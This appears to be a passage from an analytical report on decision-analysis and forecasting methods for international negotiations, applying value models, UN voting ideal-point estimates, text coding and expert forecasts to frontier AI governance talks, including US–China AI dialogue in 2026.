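Ulvila and Snider claim that the modelling helped the negotiators identify a compromise very similar to the one the conference adopted. They cannot show what the delegation would have done without the model. Neither was a disinterested judge, since Ulvila was a decision analyst and Snider's employer supplied the delegation's technical experts. Wallace does not mention the model in his detailed account of the same talks. Carter had already told the negotiators in his message to look for equivalents to double bottoms, so they may well have found this compromise anyway.

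The other countries also had to accept the compromise. Mitchell reports that segregated ballast tanks added $5 million to the price of a tanker and $1,500 to the cost of each voyage, with no economic benefit to the owner. Careful operating procedures, by contrast, could save $17,000 a voyage in oil that would otherwise have gone overboard. Most shipping states argued that limits on discharges could provide the same protection for less money. In Mitchell's view, they agreed to the tanks largely to avert a more expensive American proposal, which he describes as one for double hulls.

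The Americans could also threaten to act alone. International law did not seem to prevent them from excluding foreign ships that fell short of their standards, as the Environmental Law Reporter (1977) noted. The Coast Guard had so far declined to use its unilateral authority, but the threat became much more credible in May 1977, when the Coast Guard published proposed rules and the Senate passed a bill that went well beyond them. The House of Representatives then agreed to wait for the outcome of the conference before acting.

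A shipping state now had to compare the compromise with the possibility that American ports might impose stricter rules anyway, which lowered its reservation level in the value model. An analyst who had asked such a state only about the costs and benefits of ballast tanks could have got every weight right and still wrongly predicted that it would refuse the compromise. An analyst could make the same mistake about frontier AI wherever a large market can impose its own testing rules if the talks fail.

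Analysts also prepared American teams for two bilateral negotiations, over the Panama Canal in 1974 and over military bases in the Philippines in 1978. In the Philippine case, according to Spector, a facilitator drew out the Americans' preferences and their estimate of what the Filipino negotiators wanted. The team weighed the issues for each side and rated how attractive each side would find its own position, the other's position and a compromise between them. Ulvila, who also described this case, then tried many packages and looked for those where neither side could gain without the other losing. Raiffa's account of the Panama analysis is very similar.

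With two parties, analysts can plot every package on one chart and focus on a single counterpart, whereas the tanker team had to divide its attention among many countries. In all three cases, the Americans supplied both their own figures and the other side's. Much of what is known comes from people who did such analyses professionally.

### Several ministries, one delegation

The 1978 compromise did not settle the argument in the United States. Wallace recounts that Massachusetts circulated a petition for the original standards and others well beyond them. The environmental law centre, which had had a representative on the delegation and had testified in favour of the treaties, tried to revive a lawsuit to put the original standards into effect. *Letters/Tanker safety* (1978), published in *Science*, called on the United States to legislate alone and predicted that other maritime nations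 would quickly follow. Congress approved of the results but passed a law that was stricter on some older tankers.

A single set of weights can hide such disagreements. Suppose A's weights of 60, 25 and 15 are the average of two ministries' answers. The industry ministry, worried about trade secrets, gives testing 80, reports 5 and the fund 15. The security ministry, which wants to hear about incidents, gives them 40, 45 and 15. Both place an institute without observers 58 per cent of the way up the testing scale.

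| Package | Average | Industry ministry | Security ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer tests, mandatory reports, fund | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| Developer tests, voluntary reports, fund | 60 | 80 | 40 |
| Institute without observers, mandatory reports, fund | 60 | 51 | 68 |

Both ministries would accept the first package, so they don't need to agree on their weights before discussing it. The other two are riskier. If each ministry has a reservation level of 55, both packages look acceptable to A when the ministries' scores are averaged, but the security ministry would fight one at home and the industry ministry would fight the other. The third package is also the compromise that looked promising when A had misjudged C's preferences.

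Taking the average is a judgement, because it gives the two ministries equal influence and treats a point for one as worth the same as a point for the other. If the security ministry's answers counted for two-thirds, the second package's score would drop from 60 to 53, and A would turn it down. The cabinet, or the chief negotiator on its behalf, has to decide how much influence each ministry should have, because no formula can settle that.

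Voting on rankings does not solve the problem either. Suppose the finance ministry joins in and the three ministries are asked which issue A should try hardest to win.

| Ministry | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | Testing | Fund | Reports |
| Security | Reports | Testing | Fund |
| Finance | Fund | Reports | Testing |

Two of the three ministries rank testing above the fund, two rank the fund above reports, and two rank reports above testing, so the majority preference is circular. If the chair holds a vote between two issues and then matches the winner against the third, the third always wins. The chair can therefore decide the result by choosing the order of the votes.

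A cleverer voting rule would not remove the difficulty. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can meet four modest conditions at once. The rule should produce a consistent ranking however the members rank the options. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group should too. The group's order for any two options should depend only on how the members order those two. And no single member should always get their way. The theorem does not apply to scores, because they contain more information than rankings, but someone must then decide how one ministry's points compare with another's.

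The practical answer is to keep a separate model for each ministry and look for packages on which the models agree. Repeated sessions also help, and each ministry can give its ratings alone before the whole group sees them. In the example, both ministries give the fund 15 points, so they don't need to discuss it, but one gives reports 5 points and the other gives them 45, so they need to discuss reports at length. *An Interactive Computer Aiding System for Group Decision Making* (1978) cites two earlier studies in which immediate feedback of this kind focused groups on their real differences.

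For smaller disagreements, ranges are enough. Suppose that A's team keeps testing at 100 but can agree only that reports deserve 35 to 50 and the fund 20 to 30. The original eight packages rank the same throughout those ranges, because reports always count for more than the fund and the two together always count for less than testing.

The exact figures do matter when A compares the compromise on an institute without observers with the package of developer tests, voluntary reports and a fund. A prefers the compromise if it rates reports above 42, and the other package if it rates them below 42. The team should therefore spend its next meeting on reports, but only if it expects to face that choice. Decision analysts call a model "requisite" when its form and content are sufficient to resolve the problem (*Decision Analysis for Practitioners*, 2025). By that standard, A can leave many numbers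 vague.

### Shifting ranges, positions and leaks

Weights go out of date when the options change. If a new draft halves the fund, and A dislikes a fund in proportion to its size, A's rating for avoiding the fund falls from 25 to 12.5. The weights are then about 65 for testing, 27 for reports and 8 for the fund. If the analysts keep the old weight of 15, they will overstate by nearly a factor of two how much A should concede on other issues to avoid the fund.

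A ministry can also manipulate the range. If the finance ministry gets an absurdly large fund onto the list as the worst option, the others will sensibly give the issue a high weight, which may remain after negotiators drop the large fund. It helps to write the range next to every weight and to ask for the weights again whenever a new draft changes the range. The team then has to revisit its reservation level too, because a score of zero stands for a different package.

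Another common mistake is to record a position as if it were an interest. The American position was that new tankers should have double bottoms, and the interest behind it was less oil in the sea. An analyst who had listed double bottoms as the objective would have given the final compromise no points on that issue. Yet according to Wallace, American officials later compared the conference's package with their original proposals and found that the package would keep more oil out of the sea. "We didn't know how wise we were," he said. The comparison was the government's own, but it suggests that the delegation did not know during the talks how good a deal it was making.

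Asking "why?" several times usually reveals the interest behind a demand. A delegation that insists on testing by a national institute may want to protect secrets, build its own expertise or avoid relying on a foreign laboratory, and each reason allows different compromises. The analyst should then score the interest only once, because a list that contains both "double bottoms" and "less oil spilled in groundings" counts the same benefit twice.

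A written reservation level can harm a delegation if it leaks. If A and B are negotiating alone, they might settle on developer tests, voluntary reports and no fund, which is worth 75 points to A and 80 to B. But if B learns that A would accept anything above 55, it can hold out for the same package with a fund, which gives B its maximum of 100 and leaves A with 60.

Governments know that such papers are sensitive. Hoagbin (1981), in *A Method for Evaluating U.S. Overseas Bases*, prepared information for the American side in the 1984 talks with the Philippines, and its now-public preface still shows a struck-out confidential marking. A delegation can limit the risk by keeping its reservation level out of the shared model, so that the ministries work with weights and values while only the chief negotiator and a minister know the lowest acceptable score. The drawback is that the analysts can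 then rank the packages but cannot say which ones the delegation should refuse.

### Why few negotiators used these tools

Despite the three American cases, such tools did not become routine. Spector wrote in 1993 that international negotiators usually faced their counterparts with only their wits, their government's instructions and a little background material from their staff. Delegations often arrived at complicated multilateral talks having barely analysed their own interests, let alone anyone else's. Spector thought this was partly because most countries could not afford a detailed analysis and much of the information came too late. He and his colleagues also found that negotiators tended to regard their work as an art, had no quantitative training and knew little about research on negotiation. Analysts made matters worse by starting from a technique they wanted to apply instead of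 from what negotiators needed to know.

Cheap computers have since made the calculations trivial, but ministries are no more candid and delegates have no more time. The models also suit some stages of a negotiation better than others. A value model describes what one party wants at one moment, so Spector recommends it mainly for the period before the talks. Decision trees can follow a sequence of offers and counteroffers, including a change of instructions from home, but someone has to supply a probability for every branch. Delegates rewriting a paragraph late at night can use a ranking they already have, but they are unlikely to stop and build a tree.

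Negotiators also had little evidence that the effort would help, because the reports of success came largely from the analysts. And they may have wanted the models for different reasons than the analysts assumed. A consultant who spent forty years advising policy makers recalls in *Working with Policy Makers on Their Choices* that his clients wanted decision analysis to improve their decisions, but also to justify them and to influence other people's. These uses are legitimate, and the tanker team was glad to have a model it could use with American interest groups. But a ministry that expects to use the model to argue its case has a reason to exaggerate its ratings.

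Spector and his colleagues proposed that analysts start from the negotiators' questions, avoid jargon and work with the staff behind the delegates, at least at first. They also wanted to combine models of what the parties prefer with technical models of what each proposal would achieve. Their example was RAINS, a computer model of acid rain that a United Nations commission used to test targets for cutting emissions in Europe. The tanker delegation would have benefited from a similar model, because the comparison of oil losses came only after the deal.

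Another advantage, which Spector's advice points to, was that the negotiators did not have to take the model on trust from an outside consultant. One of the two people who wrote the 1980 account came from the Coast Guard, which did most of the delegation's technical work.

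## Estimating the preferences of other delegations

The American tanker team could question its own members at length, but it had to guess what 21 other countries wanted. A delegation in the AI talks is in the same position. Other countries' foreign ministries won't do a swing-weighting exercise for it, so it has to estimate their preferences from how their countries vote, what they write and say, and what well-informed people believe about them.

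### Placing countries on a scale

An ideal point is a delegation's estimated most preferred place on a policy scale. Political scientists usually estimate it from votes, with a model that Clinton, Jackman and Rivers set out in *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data* (2004):

P(yes) = Φ(βθ − α)

Here θ is the delegation's ideal point, while α and β describe the text under vote. The higher α is, the harder it is for the text to win support from anyone. β measures how sharply the vote separates delegations at one end of the scale from those at the other. If β is zero, a delegation's place on the scale does not affect its vote, and if β is negative, delegations nearer the low end are more likely to support the text. Φ turns the result into a probability by giving the share of a standard bell curve that lies below it, so Φ(0) is 50 per cent and Φ(1.4) is about 92 per cent.

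The formula follows from a simple account of voting. Suppose that a text would move policy from n to y, and that a delegation dislikes any outcome in proportion to its squared distance from θ. What it gains from the text is then

(θ − n)² − (θ − y)² = 2(y − n)θ − (y² − n²)

The first part corresponds to βθ and the second to α. A delegation halfway between n and y is equally likely to vote either way. The bell curve represents everything the scale leaves out, such as a late instruction from the capital.

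A computer searches for the values of θ, α and β that best fit a whole table of votes. The scale has no natural unit, because doubling every θ and halving every β gives the same probabilities. Analysts therefore commonly set the average θ to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. They also have to choose which end of the scale is positive.

United Nations delegations often abstain, which the basic formula does not allow for. Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten's *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data* (2017) treats an abstention as a middle answer between yes and no, so each text has two thresholds instead of a single α. If β is 1 and the thresholds are −0.5 and 0.5, a delegation at 0 has a 31 per cent chance of voting yes, a 31 per cent chance of voting no and a 38 per cent chance of abstaining. The paper also links one year's scale to the next by using resolutions that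 come back in the same form year after year. Without that link, an analyst cannot tell whether a country's preferences have changed or the Assembly has started voting on different things.

### The United Nations votes on AI

States have cast few recorded votes on AI, and most of them concern weapons.

| Vote | Yes | No | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI, First Committee, 2024 | 165 | 2 | 6 |
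| Military AI, General Assembly, December 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 |
| Autonomous weapons, General Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| AI in nuclear command systems, General Assembly, December 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 |
| Appointing the scientific panel, General Assembly, February 2026 | 117 | 2 | 2 |
| Russian draft on the panel and the Global Dialogue, Second Committee, November 2026 | 79 | 57 | 42 |

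In 2024 only North Korea and Russia opposed the text on military AI, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The United States voted for it. A year later the First Committee, which deals with disarmament, took up a similar text, and the United States voted against it along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) gives the committee's count as 166–5–5, while Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* gives 163–5–5. The Assembly later voted 167–5–5, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

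The first text asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, while the second set up informal exchanges in Geneva. But total support hardly changed, so it is more likely that the United States had changed its position than that the new text was much more demanding. The US administration had also changed in between. The American delegation said the resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology".

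The 2025 vote also shows a limit of using a single scale. On most UN questions the United States and Russia are far apart, with most other countries somewhere between them, but on military AI they voted together against nearly everyone else. In the model, the probability of a yes can only rise or only fall along the scale, so it cannot be low at both ends and high in the middle. The estimate of β would probably be close to zero, with the five noes attributed to chance. Analysts can add a second scale, but a handful of lopsided votes on AI is far too little data to estimate one.

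Whether a state has nuclear weapons is a better guide to its vote on nuclear command systems than any general scale. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States all voted against the text, which called for humans to keep control over these systems, as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. But France, the United Kingdom and the United States had declared in 2022 that they would keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so an analyst would have been wrong to read their votes as opposition to human control.

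### Two votes on the same panel

The UN General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue in August 2025 without a vote. When it appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote. Only the United States and Paraguay voted no, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. AP reports that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

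On 24 November 2026 the Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, voted on a Russian draft whose title expressed support for the work of the same panel and Dialogue, 72news.ru reports. This time only 79 countries voted yes. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft, and its supporters included Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar, according to Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026). The draft was due to go to the full Assembly in December.

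At least 23 countries voted to appoint the panel in February and then voted no or abstained on a Russian draft about it in November. The Assembly has 193 members, and 76 of them did not vote yes in February. In November, 99 voted no or abstained, so even if all 76 were among them, the other 23 must have voted for the panel. The true number is probably much higher, since a Russian diplomat said that Western countries had opposed the draft and most of them had backed the panel.

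The ideal-point model can account for this. The table below uses three invented positions, with β set to 2 for both votes and α set to −2.4 for the panel and 0.6 for the Russian draft.

| Invented ideal point | Probability of a yes to the panel | Probability of a yes to the Russian draft |
|---|---|---|
| United States: −2 | 5% | under 1% |
| A typical EU member: −0.5 | 92% | 5% |
| Russia: 1.5 | over 99% | 99% |

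The same three positions account for both votes, but we can't tell from the calculation what the scale measures. It could be enthusiasm for AI governance or distance from Washington. If it is distance from Washington, the Europeans could have changed their vote without changing their views on AI. Bailey and colleagues estimate their own scale from UN votes on every subject, and they interpret it as mostly measuring where countries stand towards the American-led liberal order, so a country's place on it is a poor guide to how soon that country thinks a developer should report an incident.

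It is unclear why the 57 objected to the draft. According to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, the draft opposed the monopolisation of AI by a small group of countries and corporations, called for wider access for developing countries, and left out military uses. The article quotes Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy UN envoy, who said that the Western countries were using pretexts to delay decisions, above all on technology sharing and development assistance. But this is a sponsor's account of its opponents' motives, and they may equally have disliked the wording, the sponsors, or the idea of reopening a resolution that everyone had accepted a year before.

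Other votes help a little in interpreting the 57 noes. In the same committee a year earlier, Western countries mostly abstained on Group of 77 texts on trade and debt, which passed by 124–2–47 and 126–3–49, according to the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the Second Committee* (2025). So 57 noes is more than the usual disagreement between rich and poor countries would produce. By contrast, Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* notes that 140 states supported a Chinese resolution in July 2024 that also called for wider access to AI for developing countries. Votes on outer space show a similar gap. In December 2025, a general text against an arms race there passed by 177–2–1, while one that built on a draft treaty from China and Russia passed by 123–52–5.

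These results are consistent with the sponsor having a strong effect, but they can't isolate it, because the wording also differed each time. Neither AI vote measured what states think about safety rules. The February vote was about appointing 40 people and the November vote was about a political declaration, and neither involved a choice between kinds of testing.

### Reading a no

The American vote in February was more clearly about the forum. The delegation called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", and its representative told the Assembly that the United States would support like-minded nations working together on AI. Four months later ANSI announced its project on managing the risks of frontier systems. An analyst who had coded the February vote as opposition to safety standards would not have expected that project.

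The United States also voted against many other texts. In the Second Committee in 2025, it opposed texts on debt, information technology for development and consumer product safety, the last of which passed by 171–2–1. The United States Mission to the United Nations' *Long Form Explanation of Position with Respect to All Resolutions* (2025) explained that the country's no votes in another committee that year did not signal disagreement with the merits of the causes. According to the United States' *Explanation of vote*, it dissociated itself from passages in at least sixteen First Committee texts because they mentioned the Sustainable Development Goals, gender or the Pact for the Future.

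A vote against a text is weak evidence of a delegation's views on its subject if the delegation often votes no. Suppose that the United States would have opposed a given UN text on AI with a probability of 95 per cent if it disliked safety standards and 90 per cent if it did not. Its no vote should then multiply the odds that it dislikes safety standards by only 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06. A no vote from a country that usually votes yes would be much stronger evidence.

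Ukraine abstained in February because its representative objected to the expert whom Russia had nominated, although he supported the panel and Ukraine had joined the European Union's statement welcoming it. India voted for the 2025 text on military AI as a whole but abstained on two of its paragraphs. *India's Explanations of Vote* (2025), from the Permanent Mission of India to the UN, records that India does not accept that human rights law creates obligations in armed conflict. Votes on single paragraphs are therefore more useful to an analyst than the vote on the whole text, and so are votes on amendments. When the European Union failed to amend the Group of 77's text on trade, by 54 votes to 103, its members abstained on the text itself. The final count alone would not show that they had wanted a different text and had lost.

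Some recorded votes are also mistakes. The official list has Grenada voting against the text on debt, but its delegation later said it had meant to vote in favour. Rwanda was counted in favour of the European amendment on trade, but later said it had not intended to take part. Analysts should use what delegations say they intended, especially for small countries with few recorded votes.

### Coding what delegations write and say

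Texts can show what a delegation wants on a particular issue, which votes on whole resolutions seldom do. To code the texts, the analyst lists the issues and the options on each, then writes rules for what counts as supporting an option. A rule might count "developers should be encouraged to report" as support for voluntary reporting and "developers shall report" as support for mandatory reporting. Two people then code the same documents independently.

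Two coders need to agree more often than they would by chance. Suppose they sort 100 passages into mandatory and voluntary, each marks 70 as mandatory, and they agree on 86. If each had marked 70 as mandatory at random, they would still agree on 58 on average, since 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. The usual measure, Cohen's kappa, is the coders' agreement above chance as a share of the maximum possible: (0.86 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or 0.67. Most researchers would call that acceptable but want to look at the 14 disagreements and tighten the coding rules. A language model can now do the first pass cheaply, but someone still has to check a sample of its coding against human coders in the same way.

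The statements on the panel's appointment in February 2026 make a small example. A 1 means that the delegation raised the point.

| | Vote | Inclusion or capacity of developing countries | Independence of the panel | Objection to the forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| EU members (joint statement) | Yes | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| China | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ukraine | Abstained | 0 | 1 | 0 |

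The European Union and China voted the same way, but their statements had different priorities. The zeros in the table are easy to misread. A 0 means that a delegation did not raise a point on one afternoon, or that the UN's press officers left it out of their summary, which they mark as unofficial. The European statement gets a 0 for capacity, yet according to the United Nations, when the Assembly created the panel six months earlier, Denmark had said on behalf of the European Union that it would help to build capacity, particularly in developing countries.

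Coding the original statement is better wherever possible. Klare's quotation of the American explanation in 2025 stops after the objection to centralised control over "a critical technology". Reaching Critical Will quotes more of the same sentence, in which the delegation also objected to control over American "warfighters". A coder who had only the shorter version would record an objection to global governance but miss the military objection, which may not apply to civilian standards.

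Successive drafts of a text often reveal more about delegations' preferences than their speeches do. The resolution that created the panel went through at least four revisions, and CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* lists the second, third and fourth, from 4 June, 24 June and 17 July 2025. An analyst can compare each revision with what delegations had asked for to see which of them got their wording and which gave it up. On the day the Assembly adopted the resolution, Iraq said for the Group of 77 and China that the group's flexibility should not be mistaken for compromise on its core priorities. That claim is hard to assess from the final text alone, but the drafts would show where the group had given way.

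Researchers have coded climate talks on a much larger scale. *Constructed Peer Groups and Path Dependence in International Organizations* (Castro, Hörnlein and Michaelowa, 2014) uses the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, an independent daily record of the negotiations, to trace which countries supported and opposed one another. The 1992 climate convention had divided its parties into two lists, roughly the industrialised countries and the rest. The study found that countries on different lists disagreed more than differences such as wealth and emissions would explain. This matters for coding statements on AI, because a country that speaks through the Group of 77 may be expressing the group's line more than its own, and a model built from such statements will make the members look more alike than they are.

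Computer programs can also place documents on a scale by counting words, without any coding rules. The scale reflects whatever causes the largest differences in vocabulary between the documents, which may be style or subject. These programs often discard common words first, but delegations negotiating a safety standard may be arguing over common words such as "shall" and "should".

For SC 42, text coding is mainly useful to participating national bodies, because ISO committees generally circulate ballot results and comments among their members without publishing them. The comments are well suited to coding. On ISO's comment form, each country names the clause, says whether its comment is general, technical or editorial, and proposes new wording, and the secretariat then notes what the committee decided. A delegation that coded three or four rounds of these forms would know which countries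 comment on testing clauses, what they ask for and how often they drop it.

### Asking experts for a forecast

Forecasters ask people who follow a negotiation closely to estimate three figures for each delegation on each issue, because these people know things that never appear in documents. The position is where the delegation stands on a scale from 0 to 100. Power is how much it could influence the result if it tried, relative to the most influential party. Salience is how much it cares about the issue, and so how much of that influence it would use.

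The simplest forecast is a weighted mean. Analysts multiply each position by power and salience, add up the results, and divide by the sum of the products of power and salience:

forecast = Σ(power × salience × position) ÷ Σ(power × salience)

Suppose three delegations, X, Y and Z, are discussing how much outsiders should be involved in testing, on a scale from 0 to 100. At 0 the developer tests alone, at 40 a national institute reviews the developer's results, at 60 the institute repeats some of the tests, and at 100 it does all of them.

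| | Position | Power | Salience | Power × salience | × position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 18.0 |
| Y | 80 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 38.4 |
| Z | 60 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 7.2 |
| Total | | | | 1.50 | 63.6 |

The forecast is 63.6 ÷ 1.5, or 42.4, which is close to the option of having an institute review the results. X has 60 per cent of the total weight, Y 32 per cent and Z 8 per cent. If the experts have misplaced X by 20 points, the forecast is wrong by 12 points. The same mistake about Z shifts it by only 1.6.

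Salience is a judgement about how hard each delegation will push, and it allows delegations to be compared with one another. The scores in an additive value model cannot do this, and the model's weights, which salience resembles, compare issues only within one delegation. Two experts may well use the salience scale differently.

The best-known test of such forecasts is *The European Union Decides* (2006), by Thomson, Stokman, Achen and König. It covered 66 legislative proposals and 162 disputed issues. Experts, mostly officials close to the talks, placed each government and the EU institutions on a scale from 0 to 100, and researchers compared models' forecasts with the laws the EU later passed. Simple compromise models of this kind did at least as well as elaborate models of the EU's formal procedures, but the better forecasts still typically missed by somewhat more than 20 points. For X,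 Y and Z, an error of that size would cover everything from developers testing alone under light conditions to an institute repeating some of the tests.

*Predicting Paris* (2016), by Sprinz, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, compares forecasts of the 2015 Paris climate conference from an expert survey and two simulation models. In the Exchange Model, parties trade concessions on different issues, while the Predictioneer's Game simulates rounds of bargaining. The researchers made the forecasts before the conference and later compared them with the agreement, which they coded on the same scales. The two models did not differ significantly in accuracy. The experts' combined forecast was significantly more accurate than the forecasts of individual experts.

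Part of that last result is arithmetic. If one expert predicts 30, another predicts 70 and the outcome is 55, their errors are 25 and 15, or 20 on average. The mean of their forecasts is 50, which misses by only 5. The error of the mean forecast can never be larger than the experts' average error, but it is smaller only when some experts guess too high and others too low. A delegation should therefore look for informants who rely on different sources.

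### Where one party can block

Christopher Achen, one of the editors of the EU volume, argued that such a crude formula works because it approximates Nash's bargaining solution when failure would be very bad for everyone. Suppose that each party's gain over no agreement is a large number K, minus its salience times the squared distance between the outcome and its position. Nash's rule maximises the product of the gains, giving more weight to more powerful parties. When K is very large, this amounts to minimising the weighted sum of the squared distances, which the weighted mean does.

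The same derivation shows when the formula will fail. If a party would be content with no agreement, its K is small and the approximation no longer holds for it. Suppose that X can block a decision and prefers no agreement to anything above 35. The forecast outcome of 42.4 then cannot happen, and the talks will either end at 35 or below or fail. Raising X's power in the formula would not fix this, because X's veto rules out every outcome above 35 rather than pulling the result gradually towards X.

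For the Geneva talks of November 2026, an analyst who placed the roughly 100 supporters of binding rules at 100 and the other 28 parties at 0, with equal power and salience, would have forecast the mean, 78. The conference instead adopted a text that left open whether the result would bind anyone. In a forum with a veto, the analyst should first estimate the zone of agreement, then where inside it the talks are likely to end. In SC 42, where a two-thirds majority can approve a text, the mean is a more reasonable starting point.

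The formula also requires a scale with possible outcomes between its endpoints. If the only options are "shall" at 100 and "should" at 0, a forecast of 42.4 does not correspond to any possible clause. People often misread it as a 42.4 per cent chance of "shall".

### Bluffing and silence

A delegation that expects others to compromise between the stated positions has a reason to overstate its demands. If X claims to want 0 when it really wants 20, and the experts believe it, the forecast falls from 42.4 to 30.4. If Y responds by claiming 100, the forecast rises to 36.8. A chair who used the formula to draft a compromise would reward whoever exaggerated most and carried the most weight.

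The bluff would be pointless if the outcome were the weighted median, which is the position at which the running total of weight, counted from one end of the scale, passes half. X has 60 per cent of the weight, so the median is X's position, 20. If X claimed 0, the outcome would be 0, which X likes less, and Y would gain nothing by claiming 100. Voting theorists have shown that no party can gain by misstating its position under the median rule, as long as each prefers outcomes closer to its own position. The median is unattractive as a compromise here, since Y and Z get nothing, but it gives the analyst a useful check. If a forecast depends heavily on how extreme a party's claims are, those claims need confirming.

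A delegation can check these estimates by comparing sources that have different reasons to mislead. The EU researchers checked their experts' answers against one another and against official documents. A delegation can also ask informants from more than one side, and compare what a government tells foreigners with what it tells its own parliament and industry. It should give more weight to positions for which a government makes sacrifices, such as funding a testing laboratory or voting against its usual allies, than to repeated demands that nobody expects it to win.

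A delegation can also learn what another wants by asking it to choose between packages. In the invented negotiation among A, B, C and D, A was unsure whether C cared more about mandatory reports or about institute tests. A could ask whether C, if there were no fund, would prefer developer tests with mandatory reports or institute tests with voluntary reports. On A's first estimate, C scores these packages at 60 and 50 and would choose the first. On the corrected estimate, C scores them at 45 and 65 and would choose the second. C can still lie, but lying consistently across several such choices is harder than exaggerating a single demand. C's response to a real offer is better evidence than its response to a hypothetical one, because C might be held to it.

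A delegation's silence is harder to interpret than a bluff, and it does not commit the delegation to later support. No state asked for a vote when the Assembly created the panel in August 2025, so an analyst might reasonably have recorded that every state accepted it. The following February, the United States registered its "strong objection" to the panel as then constituted. Its view may have hardened in the meantime, or it may have been reacting to the choice of members, since its representative also complained about how the panel had been chosen.

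Absence from a vote is also hard to interpret. In February, 72 of the 193 members did not vote. Some may not have cared, but a small mission may have had nobody free to attend, and a state that owes two full years of contributions can lose its vote. An analyst who codes every absence as low salience will sometimes mistake unpaid contributions for a lack of interest.

The safest course is to leave an unknown position blank and calculate how much it could change the forecast. If Z has said nothing, its position could be anywhere from 0 to 100, which puts the forecast between 37.6 and 45.6. That range is narrow enough for the delegation to accept. If X's position is unknown instead, the forecast could be anywhere from 30.4 to 90.4, so it is worth talking to X.

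## What the main delegations wanted in 2026

The United States and China would affect a forecast of frontier AI negotiations more than any other delegations. Their leaders met three times in 2026, and the meetings show what each government was willing to offer the other. The evidence is limited, though, because both governments published little and sometimes described the same meeting differently.

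### The US–China talks from May to November

The first summit took place in Beijing on 13–15 May. A White House memo had just accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). The two governments nevertheless announced new channels for consultation. According to Fudan University (2026), the summit helped put AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks between the two countries. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum of specialists at Stanford, however, called the promise of the new channels uncertain.

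On the weekend before the Washington summit in September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held talks with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng. The Americans proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that China's commerce ministry described the talks as the countries' first dialogue on AI. However, officials from the two countries had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden.

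In public, President Trump sounded much less interested. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, before meeting President Xi Jinping, he posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. A few hours later, Xi stood beside Trump and spoke of a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

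The White House published the results late on 25 September. Its fact sheet, quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a communication channel for incidents. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. Super intelligence is Trump's preferred name for AI, and the White House claimed that both sides had agreed to use it. But the Chinese account of the November summit still refers to artificial intelligence in the English version given in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

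Bessent gave the most specific American account of the dialogue's purpose in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. He added that both should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

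Six days later, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips and servers. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, so Bessent's department was preparing the dialogue and the restriction at the same time. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

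Trump and Xi were due to work out the details of the incident channel in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. Shortly before the meeting, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the US opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Afterwards he told Fox News that he and Xi both favoured regulation for safety reasons and wanted to work together on sensible rules (Shakil, Martinez and Rozen, 2026, *Trump: Xi und ich sind für moderate KI-Regulierung*). According to the Chinese account, Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks.

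The most concrete result came out a day later, when Bessent said in a television interview that the two presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by 28 November neither side had explained how it would work. Its scope is also unclear, because Bessent referred first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The second wording might allow a commander to let a program choose a minor target, which the first would forbid.

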